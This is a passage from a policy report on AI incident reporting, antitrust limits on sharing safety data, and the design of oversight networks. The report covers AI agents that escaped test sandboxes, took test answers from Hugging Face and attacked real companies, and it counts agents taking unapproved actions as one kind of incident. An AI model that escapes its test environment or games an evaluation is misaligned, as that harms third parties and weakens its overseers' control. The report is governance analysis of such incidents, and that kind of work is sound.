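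The EU and US definitions overlap only partly, so a network could not simply add the authorities' incident totals together. If a general-purpose model contributed to one person's death, a company following the EU code would have ten days to report it. The same death would not count in California or New York unless it involved stolen or altered weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. A model that deceived its developer without harming anyone might count in those states but not in the EU, where the Act's definition requires harm.

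Most other countries have less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and incident reports often went through channels that governments had built for other purposes.

### Public incident databases

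Anyone can use the public databases of AI incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable media for reports of harm, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also accept submissions from the public. These databases can include incidents involving products that the frontier laws don't cover, but a fault that spreads through sixty hospitals would appear only after somebody noticed it and made it public.

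The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. If incidents are independent, this 55% rise is too large to be chance, but it could still reflect more press interest, more volunteers or more use of AI. If use grew by more than 55%, the number of incidents per use fell.

The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that its editors had not applied any single scheme to every entry.

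Reports from people are still worth collecting. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Why organisations hold back

**Liability.** An incident report can help someone sue or fine the company that wrote it. The EU code says reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can seek penalties from large developers. Neither state's law has an equivalent of the aviation rule that stops the FAA from using a pilot's report to NASA in enforcement.

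Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain them with an ordinary request. The reporting provisions don't expressly bar a court from ordering a company to hand over the same report in a lawsuit. If a state shares a report with a federal agency, the state's exemption doesn't control what that agency must release, so a company's lawyers would have to consider the disclosure rules of every body that might eventually hold a copy.

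**Reputation.** Like Hospital A in the earlier example, a company that reports more incidents can seem more dangerous than one that searches for them less thoroughly. Anonymised totals reduce this problem, but less so for frontier developers because there are so few of them.

Companies can free-ride on incident reporting, because each gains from the others' reports but bears the cost of its own. Suppose six companies each have one near miss a year. Reporting it costs a company $300,000 in staff time, legal advice and embarrassment, and the lesson saves each of the other five $200,000.

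| | The company reports | The company stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The other five report | Gains $700,000 | Gains $1 million |
| The other five stay silent | Loses $300,000 | Gains nothing |

Each company is $300,000 better off staying silent, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody reports and each misses out on $700,000 a year.

### Voluntary and compulsory reporting compared

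A voluntary group can discourage free-riding by expelling members that hide incidents. If membership is worth $700,000 a year for five years, expulsion would cost a company $3.5 million, and reporting would be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught were above about 9%. But a member with nothing to report looks the same as one that is hiding something. A group of six may notice when one company never contributes, but an exchange with 120 members probably won't.

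A law can punish failure to report with a fine instead of expulsion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If reporting would cost a company $300,000, a $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper only when the chance of getting caught is above 30%. For a $3 million fine, the threshold is 10%.

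Cutting the cost of reporting can achieve as much as raising the fine. If legal protection reduced that cost to $100,000, the chance of detection at which a $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile would also fall to 10%. But if a company expected a report to lead to a $2 million lawsuit, a $1 million fine would give it no financial reason to report, even if the state caught every offender. These figures exclude any public anger over a cover-up, which could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

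A company's chance of being caught hiding an AI incident depends on who else knows about it. If its AI agent breaks into another company, the victim may notice, so hiding the incident is risky. If a safeguard stops the agent at the last moment, perhaps only a few employees know. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers make silence somewhat riskier, but a state would still find it hard to enforce a general duty to report near misses. Compulsory reporting is therefore better suited to serious harm to outsiders, while near misses are better reported through an easy-to-use, protected channel.

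Schwab and colleagues describe a comparison of SB 53 and the EU rules, which found that neither had a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. If 40 companies each had a minor failure from the same model update, none would have to tell the authorities, however large the total harm.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how warnings about AI incidents spread today. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when two of the models left the isolated test environment and took test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Similar problems were then discovered elsewhere.

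| Date in 2026 | What others learned |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the intrusion |
| 31 July | Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests, with one attack reaching a real cybersecurity company |
| Also in July | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unapproved action against real systems or people |
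| Later | Google confirmed that its models had also escaped a test environment and attacked real companies |

SiliconANGLE gives the dates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures but not when each company discovered its problem. An early warning from OpenAI might have prevented Anthropic's incidents if they happened after 21 July, but could only have helped Anthropic find them sooner if they happened before then.

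The Forum could have been the fastest way to send a private warning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all members, and the agreement covers dangerous cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. OpenAI could have told the others the same day to check whether their test environments were really isolated. There appears to be no public account of whether it did. A warning sent under the agreement wouldn't have reached Hugging Face or the UK institute.

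California's law might not have applied. The intrusion caused no known injuries and seems to have done far less than $1 billion in damage. The clause most likely to apply covers models that deceive their developer. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that its agents had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

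Even if the law applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report. That deadline would have fallen on 5 August at the latest, after Anthropic's announcement. The law allows the state to share a report with other parts of government but has no provision for warning other developers.

If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU code would have given a signatory five days to report it, so the AI Office would have heard by 26 July. But the Commission could not yet enforce the underlying duty, and the code doesn't require the office to alert other companies. New York's law would have set a deadline of 24 July at the latest, but it wasn't in force and uses the same narrow definition as California's.

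SAFE seems the best match for the event, since it would cover agent misbehaviour and notify affected organisations. Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion and one of SAFE's drafters, could have reported it. But the alliance launched only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the three developers whose models were involved had not joined by the time of the draft. The public databases could have recorded the incident once it became public.

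As far as is known, the warning spread through OpenAI's own announcement, which reached everyone at once. A public announcement can bring the same lawsuits and bad publicity as a formal report, so the next company to find such a problem may hesitate to announce it.

A network could have asked everyone who runs such tests whether any agent had reached an outside system. The answers might have shown by late July that several organisations had the same weakness, and none would have had to explain how the attacks worked. No existing channel includes all of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK institute, so nobody was able to ask all four.

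## Antitrust law: which shared data is lawful and whether AI needs an exemption

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, so antitrust law applies to what they tell each other, even about safety. Most of the data an oversight network needs is probably lawful to share, because it has little to do with prices or output and companies would send it to overseers instead of to their rivals. The law is much stricter about sharing costs and future plans, and stricter still about agreements to slow AI development.

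### How shared data can help competitors collude

Competitors can keep prices high without any agreement if each knows the others would quickly notice a price cut.

Suppose two companies sell similar AI subscriptions at a high price, and each earns $10 million a month. If one secretly offered discounts, it would earn $18 million a month until the other found out. The two would then compete hard for a year, earning $5 million a month each, before prices recovered.

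If the discounts stayed secret for *L* months, the company offering them would gain $8 million × *L* and then lose $5 million × 12, or $60 million. The discounts would therefore be profitable only if they stayed secret for more than 7.5 months. If the companies exchanged sales figures every month, neither would have a reason to offer discounts, and customers would keep paying the high price even though the companies had never discussed prices.

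Exchanging data can also strengthen competition. A hospital that learns its software misses twice as many bleeds as the average can demand a better product or switch suppliers. The law therefore has to distinguish harmful exchanges from useful ones.

### The tests in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing a practice's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff first has to show the harm. The defendant can answer with a benefit, and the plaintiff can then argue that the defendant could have achieved it in a less harmful way.

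An agreement between competitors to exchange information can itself be illegal. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which together accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States. On request, they told each other the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They hadn't agreed on what to charge, but the Court found that the exchange had stabilised prices. It stressed that a few sellers dominated the market and that customers saw little difference between their boxes.

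The Court added in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that such exchanges are not illegal *per se* and can make a market more competitive. The most important factors are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and current prices are the most dangerous to share. The companies in that case had phoned one another to check what discounts they were offering, which they said they did to comply with a law on price discrimination. The Court did not accept this as an automatic defence.

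Frontier AI looks risky on the first factor because so few companies train the most capable models. Whether their data sharing is lawful will therefore depend heavily on what they share.

A safety purpose does not necessarily protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that "competition itself is unreasonable".

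AI developers would face the same problem if they argued that competing less would make AI safer. They would have a better argument if exchanging data improved their products while they kept competing. For example, if each company used a shared jailbreak to repair its own model, customers would get safer models and could still choose between them.

### The rules in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices" that do so, which can fall short of an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company may break the law by receiving a rival's confidential plans at a single meeting. The Commission presumes that the company will use the plans unless the company clearly objects.

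The guidelines treat some exchanges as restrictions "by object", so the Commission doesn't have to show that they had any effect. These include exchanges about future prices and about future product features that matter to consumers. For other exchanges, the Commission looks at the likely effects. It sets no age at which data become safe to share, because that depends on how fast the market changes. In the subscription example, figures three months old would still have exposed a discount in time to make it unprofitable.

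Companies can defend a restriction under Article 101(3) if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. This arguably gives companies more room than US law does to justify a restriction on safety grounds, but they must prove all four conditions.

Under the guidelines, competitors can also usually build a shared database of suppliers with good or bad environmental and labour practices, as long as nobody has to buy from or avoid a particular supplier. A register of which AI models hospitals or banks depend on would be similar in form, although the guidelines don't discuss one.

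In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler in regular technical meetings on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers were free to discuss the technology, but they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that compared their safeguards could slip into a similar understanding that none of them would do more than the minimum.

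### The guidance that US agencies withdrew

For decades, companies could check a planned exchange against published guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law. Their statements on health care, first issued in 1993, described a "safety zone" in which they would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data. It had three conditions:

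- a third party ran the survey
- the data were more than three months old
- each published figure combined data from at least five organisations, none of which contributed more than 25% of it, and nobody could work out an individual organisation's data

Companies in other industries also relied on these conditions, as the American Action Forum points out. The agencies withdrew the statements in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, explaining that these were no longer reliable for modern markets (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*).

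Nothing appears to have replaced either document. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed information and data sharing as a possible subject. The comment period closed on 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines in July.

The withdrawals removed an assurance about when the agencies would leave companies alone, but they did not make any exchange illegal, because the law comes from statutes and court decisions. The old conditions are still a useful test, and a small network has trouble meeting them. In the earlier example, developer B had 12 of the 23 incidents that A, B and C reported, or 52%. Their total would fail the third condition because it has too few contributors and one of them dominates it. A total from sixty hospitals of similar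 size would easily meet that condition.

### Agri Stats: when the data collector is the defendant

Antitrust enforcers can also sue the company that collects the data. Agri Stats took figures on prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems and sent them back in detailed reports. Its customers made more than 90% of US sales of broiler chicken, 80% of pork and 90% of turkey, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*.

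The Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats in 2023. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) summarises their case. The plaintiffs alleged that Agri Stats had only "loosely anonymized" its data, some of which it collected weekly, and had encouraged meat processors to raise prices and restrict output. The plaintiffs knew of few if any processors that had used Agri Stats' reports to cut prices and win customers. Restaurants and shops that bought the meat couldn't get the reports.

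Agri Stats replied that nobody had shown statistically that prices had risen or output had fallen across the market. It also compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, which can help companies cut costs. The court refused to end the case before trial, and the two sides then settled, so no judge decided which was right.

The Justice Department filed the proposed settlement on 7 May 2026. These are its main terms, as the department and WilmerHale describe them:

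| Subject | What Agri Stats would have to do |
|---|---|
| Prices | Stop providing sales reports and non-public prices |
| Identity | Hide which processors, and how many, are behind a figure, and stop ranking them |
| Detail | Report many industry-wide figures no more finely than by quarters of the industry |
| Age | Use data at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for production decisions |
| Access | Offer most of its data to buyers in the United States on fair terms |
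| Supervision | Report to a monitor for up to seven years |

The settlement takes effect only if the court approves it after a public comment period, and there appears to be no report that it has. Agri Stats has also agreed to settle several related lawsuits, according to DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026).

A network that counted missed bleeds would be very different from Agri Stats, which sold meat processors one another's prices. But the network couldn't rely only on having a third party remove the names, because Agri Stats did that too. The antitrust risk depends mainly on what competitors get back and what they can do with it.

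One term bars Agri Stats from saying how many processors are behind a figure. A similar limit would be awkward for a network, because readers of an incident total need to know how much of the sector it covers. The term binds only Agri Stats, and a network could probably reduce its antitrust risk by stating its coverage as a range, such as "between half and three-quarters of hospitals".

### Four kinds of AI data

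No court appears to have ruled on exchanges of AI safety data. The table roughly ranks four kinds of data by the antitrust risk frontier developers would face if they sent them directly to one another. The ranking is based on the factors in *Container* and *Gypsum*.

| Data | What a competitor could do with it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak sample | Repair its own safeguards | Low |
| Incident rates by product | Improve its safety, or stop trying once it sees that others are no better | Medium |
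| Computing costs | Estimate how low a rival could set its prices | High |
| Planned release dates | Delay its own release without fear of losing customers | Highest |

**A jailbreak sample** contains nothing about prices or output. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a jailbreak sample is a similar kind of technical warning. Pillsbury cites the 2014 statement as one of several signs that the agencies accept collaboration in the public interest. The antitrust risk would rise if the sample named an unreleased model, or if the companies agreed to refuse service to a customer who had used the jailbreak, which could amount to a boycott.

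**Incident rates** reflect quality, which companies compete on as well as price. A network also needs the number of uses to calculate a rate, and revealing that number is a less obvious danger because it is close to a sales figure. If a developer reported 20 incidents and a rate of 2 per million uses, its rivals could work out that customers had used the product 10 million times.

**Computing costs** make up a large part of the cost of providing AI. A company that knew its rival's costs could judge whether the rival could cut prices, and so how high it could set its own. Companies that rent computers from the same suppliers could also use the figures to hold down what they pay.

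**Planned release dates** concern the future, so competitors can still change their behaviour in response. Suppose two developers each want three more months to test a model but fear that the other will release first. If each knew the other's date, both could wait. The extra testing might make the models safer, but customers would get them later, and the exchange would have much the same effect as an agreement to delay.

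### What makes an exchange safer

A network can usually get the information it needs in a form that is less useful for collusion.

| Data | Safer version | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak sample | Leave out the names of customers and unreleased models | Very little |
| Incident rates by product | Overseers see current figures, while companies see only older sector totals | Companies learn of small changes later |
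| Computing costs | Report whether a model's training passed a legal threshold, not what it cost | Very little, because overseers rarely need costs |
| Planned release dates | Each company tells only its own overseer | Companies cannot plan around one another's releases |

**Older data** is less useful for collusion but also less useful for safety, because warnings go out of date quickly. The network can avoid this conflict by delaying only the figures that companies see. Overseers could monitor the sector's current incident count and tell companies about it immediately if it set off an alarm.

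Aggregating data reduces antitrust risk only if nobody can work out an individual company's data from the aggregate, which is hard to ensure in a small group even with secure computation. A court would probably care about what the companies could learn from the result, however well the network had encrypted the inputs.

**A neutral holder** helps if it keeps competitors from seeing one another's data. It should have no financial interest in the companies' profits and should not advise them on prices or release dates. The Agri Stats settlement suggests that enforcers object less to figures that customers can see. A network could therefore publish its sector totals, but it should keep jailbreaks private, because publishing them would help attackers.

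**Government compulsion** affects whether sharing data is lawful more than any other factor. A developer that reports an incident to California because SB 53 requires it has not made an agreement with its competitors. This protection covers only what the law requires, so the developer would take on a new antitrust risk if it also sent the report to its rivals.

States can authorise cooperation that federal antitrust law would otherwise ban. Under a doctrine that dates from 1943, private companies can be immune if a state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what they do. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that any state could use this doctrine to let AI companies coordinate on safety.

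The state must actively supervise the network for immunity to apply. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused immunity to North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, because the state had not actively supervised it. A state network run by AI developers could be refused immunity for the same reason. State immunity would also not protect companies in the EU.

These points favour a federated oversight network over an exchange among companies, because overseers don't compete to sell AI. Antitrust risk returns when the network sends results back to the companies, so the network could concentrate its legal checks on that step.

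### Sharing data and agreeing to slow down

Much of the public argument about antitrust and AI is about joint delays and not about data.

| | Sharing safety data | Agreeing to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| What each company gives up | Some secrecy | Its freedom to decide when to develop or release a model |
| Likely US test | Rule of reason | Possibly illegal *per se* |
| Does a network need it to detect risk? | Yes | No |

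*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026, in which four paying customers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development. Six days before the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it the same day. The customers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to the companies doing so together, which they say would give subscribers less for their money.

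The suit has not established that any agreement existed, but it still matters to people designing a network, because plaintiffs often use exchanges of information as evidence of a secret agreement. The customers would have had a stronger case if the four companies had also been sending one another their release dates. A network that never gave developers one another's release dates would be easier to defend.

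### The bill of July 2026

Two senators and two members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about any of six risks, or help one another deal with them:

1. A hostile country steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
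2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure in a way that is likely to have a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety.
4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or greatly helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
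6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the first five, or that benefits a hostile country.

The hostile countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk, which the bill defines as letting no more than an insubstantial part of the activity serve any other purpose. A company that receives information must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. The exemption for sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so it wouldn't cover sharing information about computing costs.

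The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that relied on it in court would have to show that it more likely than not qualified. In practice, the company would need records of why it shared each item and who used it.

A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development or release in order to reduce one of the six risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and of what they planned to restrict. They would not have to wait for a reply or get approval, and the bill would keep the notice from the public.

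*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the sponsors' summary from Senator Schiff's office, says companies must give notice "before any coordinated action". The bill's text requires notice only for joint delays and limits, so companies could share information without telling anyone. The list of practices that remain illegal, such as boycotts and price-fixing, also applies by its terms only to the clause on sharing. The clause on joint delays and limits therefore has less explicit restrictions, although it has more potential for harm. A joint delay would still have to meet the exclusive-purpose test, which should exclude most disguised cartels.

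The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop companies that had acted in good faith if the attorney general showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, if three developers delayed a model that defenders urgently needed to find security flaws, a court could order them to end the delay even if their motives were good.

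The bill does not appear to have moved past its first stage. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists the latest action as its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Supporters have also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains an earlier version of the bill from June, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. No exemption appears to have become law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs if it has not passed by 3 January 2027.

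### Would routine governance metrics qualify?

The bill covers severe security threats, but much of what a network would measure is more ordinary. The table applies the six risks to some typical metrics.

| Metric | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that escaped a test environment | Probably | They reduce people's control of AI |
| Blocked requests for help with biological weapons | Probably | They show how AI could help someone make a weapon |
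| Number of hospitals using one scan-reading model | Unclear | Its failure could threaten public health, but only if it were severe enough |
| Bleeds missed by hospital software | Probably not in a normal month | A few misses at each hospital do not disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Number of banks relying on one AI supplier | Unclear | The harm might be only economic |
| Wrongly refused loans or refunds | No | None of the six risks fits |
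| Share of planned audits completed | Only sometimes | It depends on what the audits check |

For the hospital software, the exemption might apply only after the network had found the fault. A fault that doubled missed bleeds across sixty hospitals might count as a threat to public health, so companies could share information about it under the bill. The routine monthly counts that revealed the fault would probably not have qualified.

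The July bill covers banks more narrowly than the June amendment did. The amendment covered infrastructure failures that affected "national economic security", but the bill leaves those words out. If many banks' payment systems failed because they used the same model, the companies would have to show a significant effect on security, public health or safety, and economic damage might not be enough.

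The exclusive-purpose test could also make mixing metrics risky. If developers exchanged a monthly report in which half the figures concerned escaped agents and half wrong refunds, a court might find that more than an insubstantial part of it served another purpose. The developers would be safer exchanging two separate reports.

The bill would leave uncovered metrics under the rule of reason, as they are now, so it would not make sharing them illegal. But cautious lawyers might treat the list of six as the limit of what is safe, and companies might then share less about everyday failures than they would have without the bill.

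### The case for an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the most detailed argument for the bill. It focuses on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models deceptively and on a large scale. According to the sponsors' summary, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

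Pooled data could help detect such a campaign. Developers could compare details such as network addresses and patterns of behaviour to see whether accounts on different services were linked.

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. This is the clearest public evidence that antitrust law, or fear of it, has prevented a specific discussion about AI security.

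According to Just Security, the existing ways for companies to get assurance that a plan is legal are too slow. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months. A separate law reduces the penalties for joint research if the companies notify the government, but it suits formal contracts better than a quick call between engineers.

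New guidance from the agencies would solve only part of the problem, because customers and states could still sue. Customers who win a federal antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against sharing data even if they expect the company would win in court.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Companies were still uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted such sharing from antitrust law. The July 2026 bill copies the Act's central wording and several of its definitions.

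The 2015 Act is an imperfect precedent because it also restricts how governments may use shared threat information to regulate the companies that supplied it, and the new bill does not. A developer protected from antitrust suits could therefore still fear that its regulator would use what it had shared. The new bill also has no expiry date, whereas the 2015 Act was temporary. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February 2026 Congress extended the Act only until the end of September.

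Supporters of the bill have interests in it. The article is by people who work through the Law Reform Institute, which developed a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Meserole represents companies that would gain legal protection. Developers also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, because it helps rivals copy their products cheaply. This commercial motive would make it harder to prove an exclusive purpose.

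It is also hard to tell how much antitrust law deters companies from cooperating. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released, and an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may explain this limit. But companies also have a commercial reason to keep unreleased models away from competitors, and Just Security itself accepts that rivalry may limit cooperation. Companies would still have that reason not to share if they were given an antitrust exemption.

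### The replies

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) prefers private standard-setting to an agreement that simply restrains innovation. Competing companies making such an agreement would choose the most profitable pace of innovation, and Hovenkamp doubts they could be trusted to choose the best one for society. About 600 private bodies already set standards in the United States, and courts usually accept reasonable standards. Members of a standard-setting body can also agree not to use a product it has found unsafe.

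A standards body could do part of a network's work without exchanging confidential data. For example, it could define what counts as an incident, decide how to count uses of an AI agent and set a common format for reports. Overseers could then collect the figures separately.

Companies can also abuse standard-setting. In one case that Hovenkamp describes, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring organised their members to vote against plastic pipes, regardless of the plastic pipes' merits. AI companies could similarly pack a meeting on definitions and vote for whichever method of counting uses made their products look safest.

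Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance from the agencies instead of an exemption. They thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety work, and some pointed to business review letters. One cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned against letting agencies weigh lost competition against other social goals. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

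The Chamber asked the experts about coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers are only indirect evidence about data sharing. Still, experts who see no need to exempt joint delays would presumably see even less need to exempt sharing incident counts.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but suggest how to organise safety talks in the meantime. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

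The charge has more force against an exemption for joint delays than against one for data. A delay could protect the profits of the companies that agreed to it, whatever their motives, while sharing a jailbreak offers little opportunity for that. The companies also don't all make the same request. Huamani reports that Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Altman's answer makes it harder to claim that the whole industry is seeking legal protection, but it also weakens the claim that the industry can't cooperate without it.

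Congress could pass the bill's clause on sharing information without the clause on delays. That would allow the conversations Meserole described, except for any about jointly restricting access to models. It would help a federated network less, because its overseers mostly don't compete and its ordinary metrics mostly fall outside the six risks.

A network would gain more from new guidance than from an exemption. The guidance could set out how old shared data must be, how it must be aggregated and whether a neutral party must hold it, like the conditions the agencies withdrew in 2023. Before it started, a network could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter to find out whether the department objected to its definitions and data rules. Such letters take too long for engineers who need to warn competitors about an attack the same day, but a network would take months to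 agree its rules anyway and could seek a letter during that time.

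## Who should run the network, and who must act on what it finds

Even when its members can lawfully share comparable figures, a network needs someone to run it and someone to act on its warnings. These can be different organisations, because holding other people's data and ordering a company to change its product require different strengths.

### Four properties of an overseer

An overseer can have any one of four properties without the other three, but people often call an overseer independent, or say that it has enforcement power, as though one good quality implied the rest.

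| Property | Meaning | Someone who has only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The organisations it watches can't choose its leaders, cut its budget or edit its findings | A university researcher who studies AI failures from press reports |
| Access | It can see the data it needs in time to use them | A consultant who reads a developer's internal records and whom the developer can dismiss |
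| Power to compel | It can order an organisation to do something, such as withdraw an update, and punish a refusal | A minister who can ban a product but receives no incident data, has no deadline for deciding and serves a government that owns shares in the supplier |
| Duty to act | It must respond to a danger by a set time and answer to someone if it doesn't | A supplier's complaints officer who must answer every complaint within ten days but can't see the software's logs or order a repair |

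Real overseers usually have two or three of these. Before the 2025 collision, the FAA had data and the power to act on it, but no deadline for doing so. The same was true of the Federal Reserve before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

US oversight of frontier AI has mostly given agencies access to models without regulatory power. Under a June 2026 presidential order, developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Participation is voluntary, and the agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

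The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in a proposed framework that would make testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compulsory. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. If five companies submitted models and the center had enough staff to test only two in time, the other three could be released without a finished test.

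### Three kinds of host

A government agency, an industry body or a neutral third party could run the network.

| | Government agency | Industry body | Neutral third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from companies | Usually strong, though ministers may interfere | Weak | Strong if companies don't control its board or budget |
| Access | Compulsory where a law provides for it, otherwise by agreement | Good for members' data, poor for everyone else's | Whatever contributors agree to send |
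| Power to compel | Yes, within its legal remit | Only over members, who can leave | None |
| Duty to act | A law can impose one | Members can promise one | It can have a duty to warn, but it can't order a repair |
| Funding | Taxes or a levy | Members' fees | Grants, a levy or fees |
| Membership | Every organisation the law covers | Companies that apply and that existing members accept | Anyone who signs the agreement |
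| Likeliest route to capture | Staff who move to and from the companies | Members write their own rules | Dependence on a few large contributors |

Regulatory capture means that an overseer comes to serve the organisations it oversees instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before 2008. It also points out that most people who can test frontier models competently already work for private companies, so even a publicly funded agency would have to recruit from the industry it oversees.

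A voluntary network can also be captured by the organisations that supply its data. Suppose three suppliers provide 70% of its records and can leave at any time. The staff would know that the network could lose most of its data over one finding that embarrassed those suppliers. Even with public funding, the network would face this threat unless reporting were compulsory.

The best host depends partly on the size of the sector. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers. But an agency watching every hospital and employer would have to rely on the bodies that already oversee them.

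No host in the table is strong on all four properties, which is an argument for dividing the work. A neutral third party could hold the pooled data and have a duty to warn, while existing regulators kept their powers and took on a duty to reply. Companies would probably trust this arrangement more than one that gave a regulator their full records. Its weak point is that a warning can stall between the third party and the regulators.

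### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

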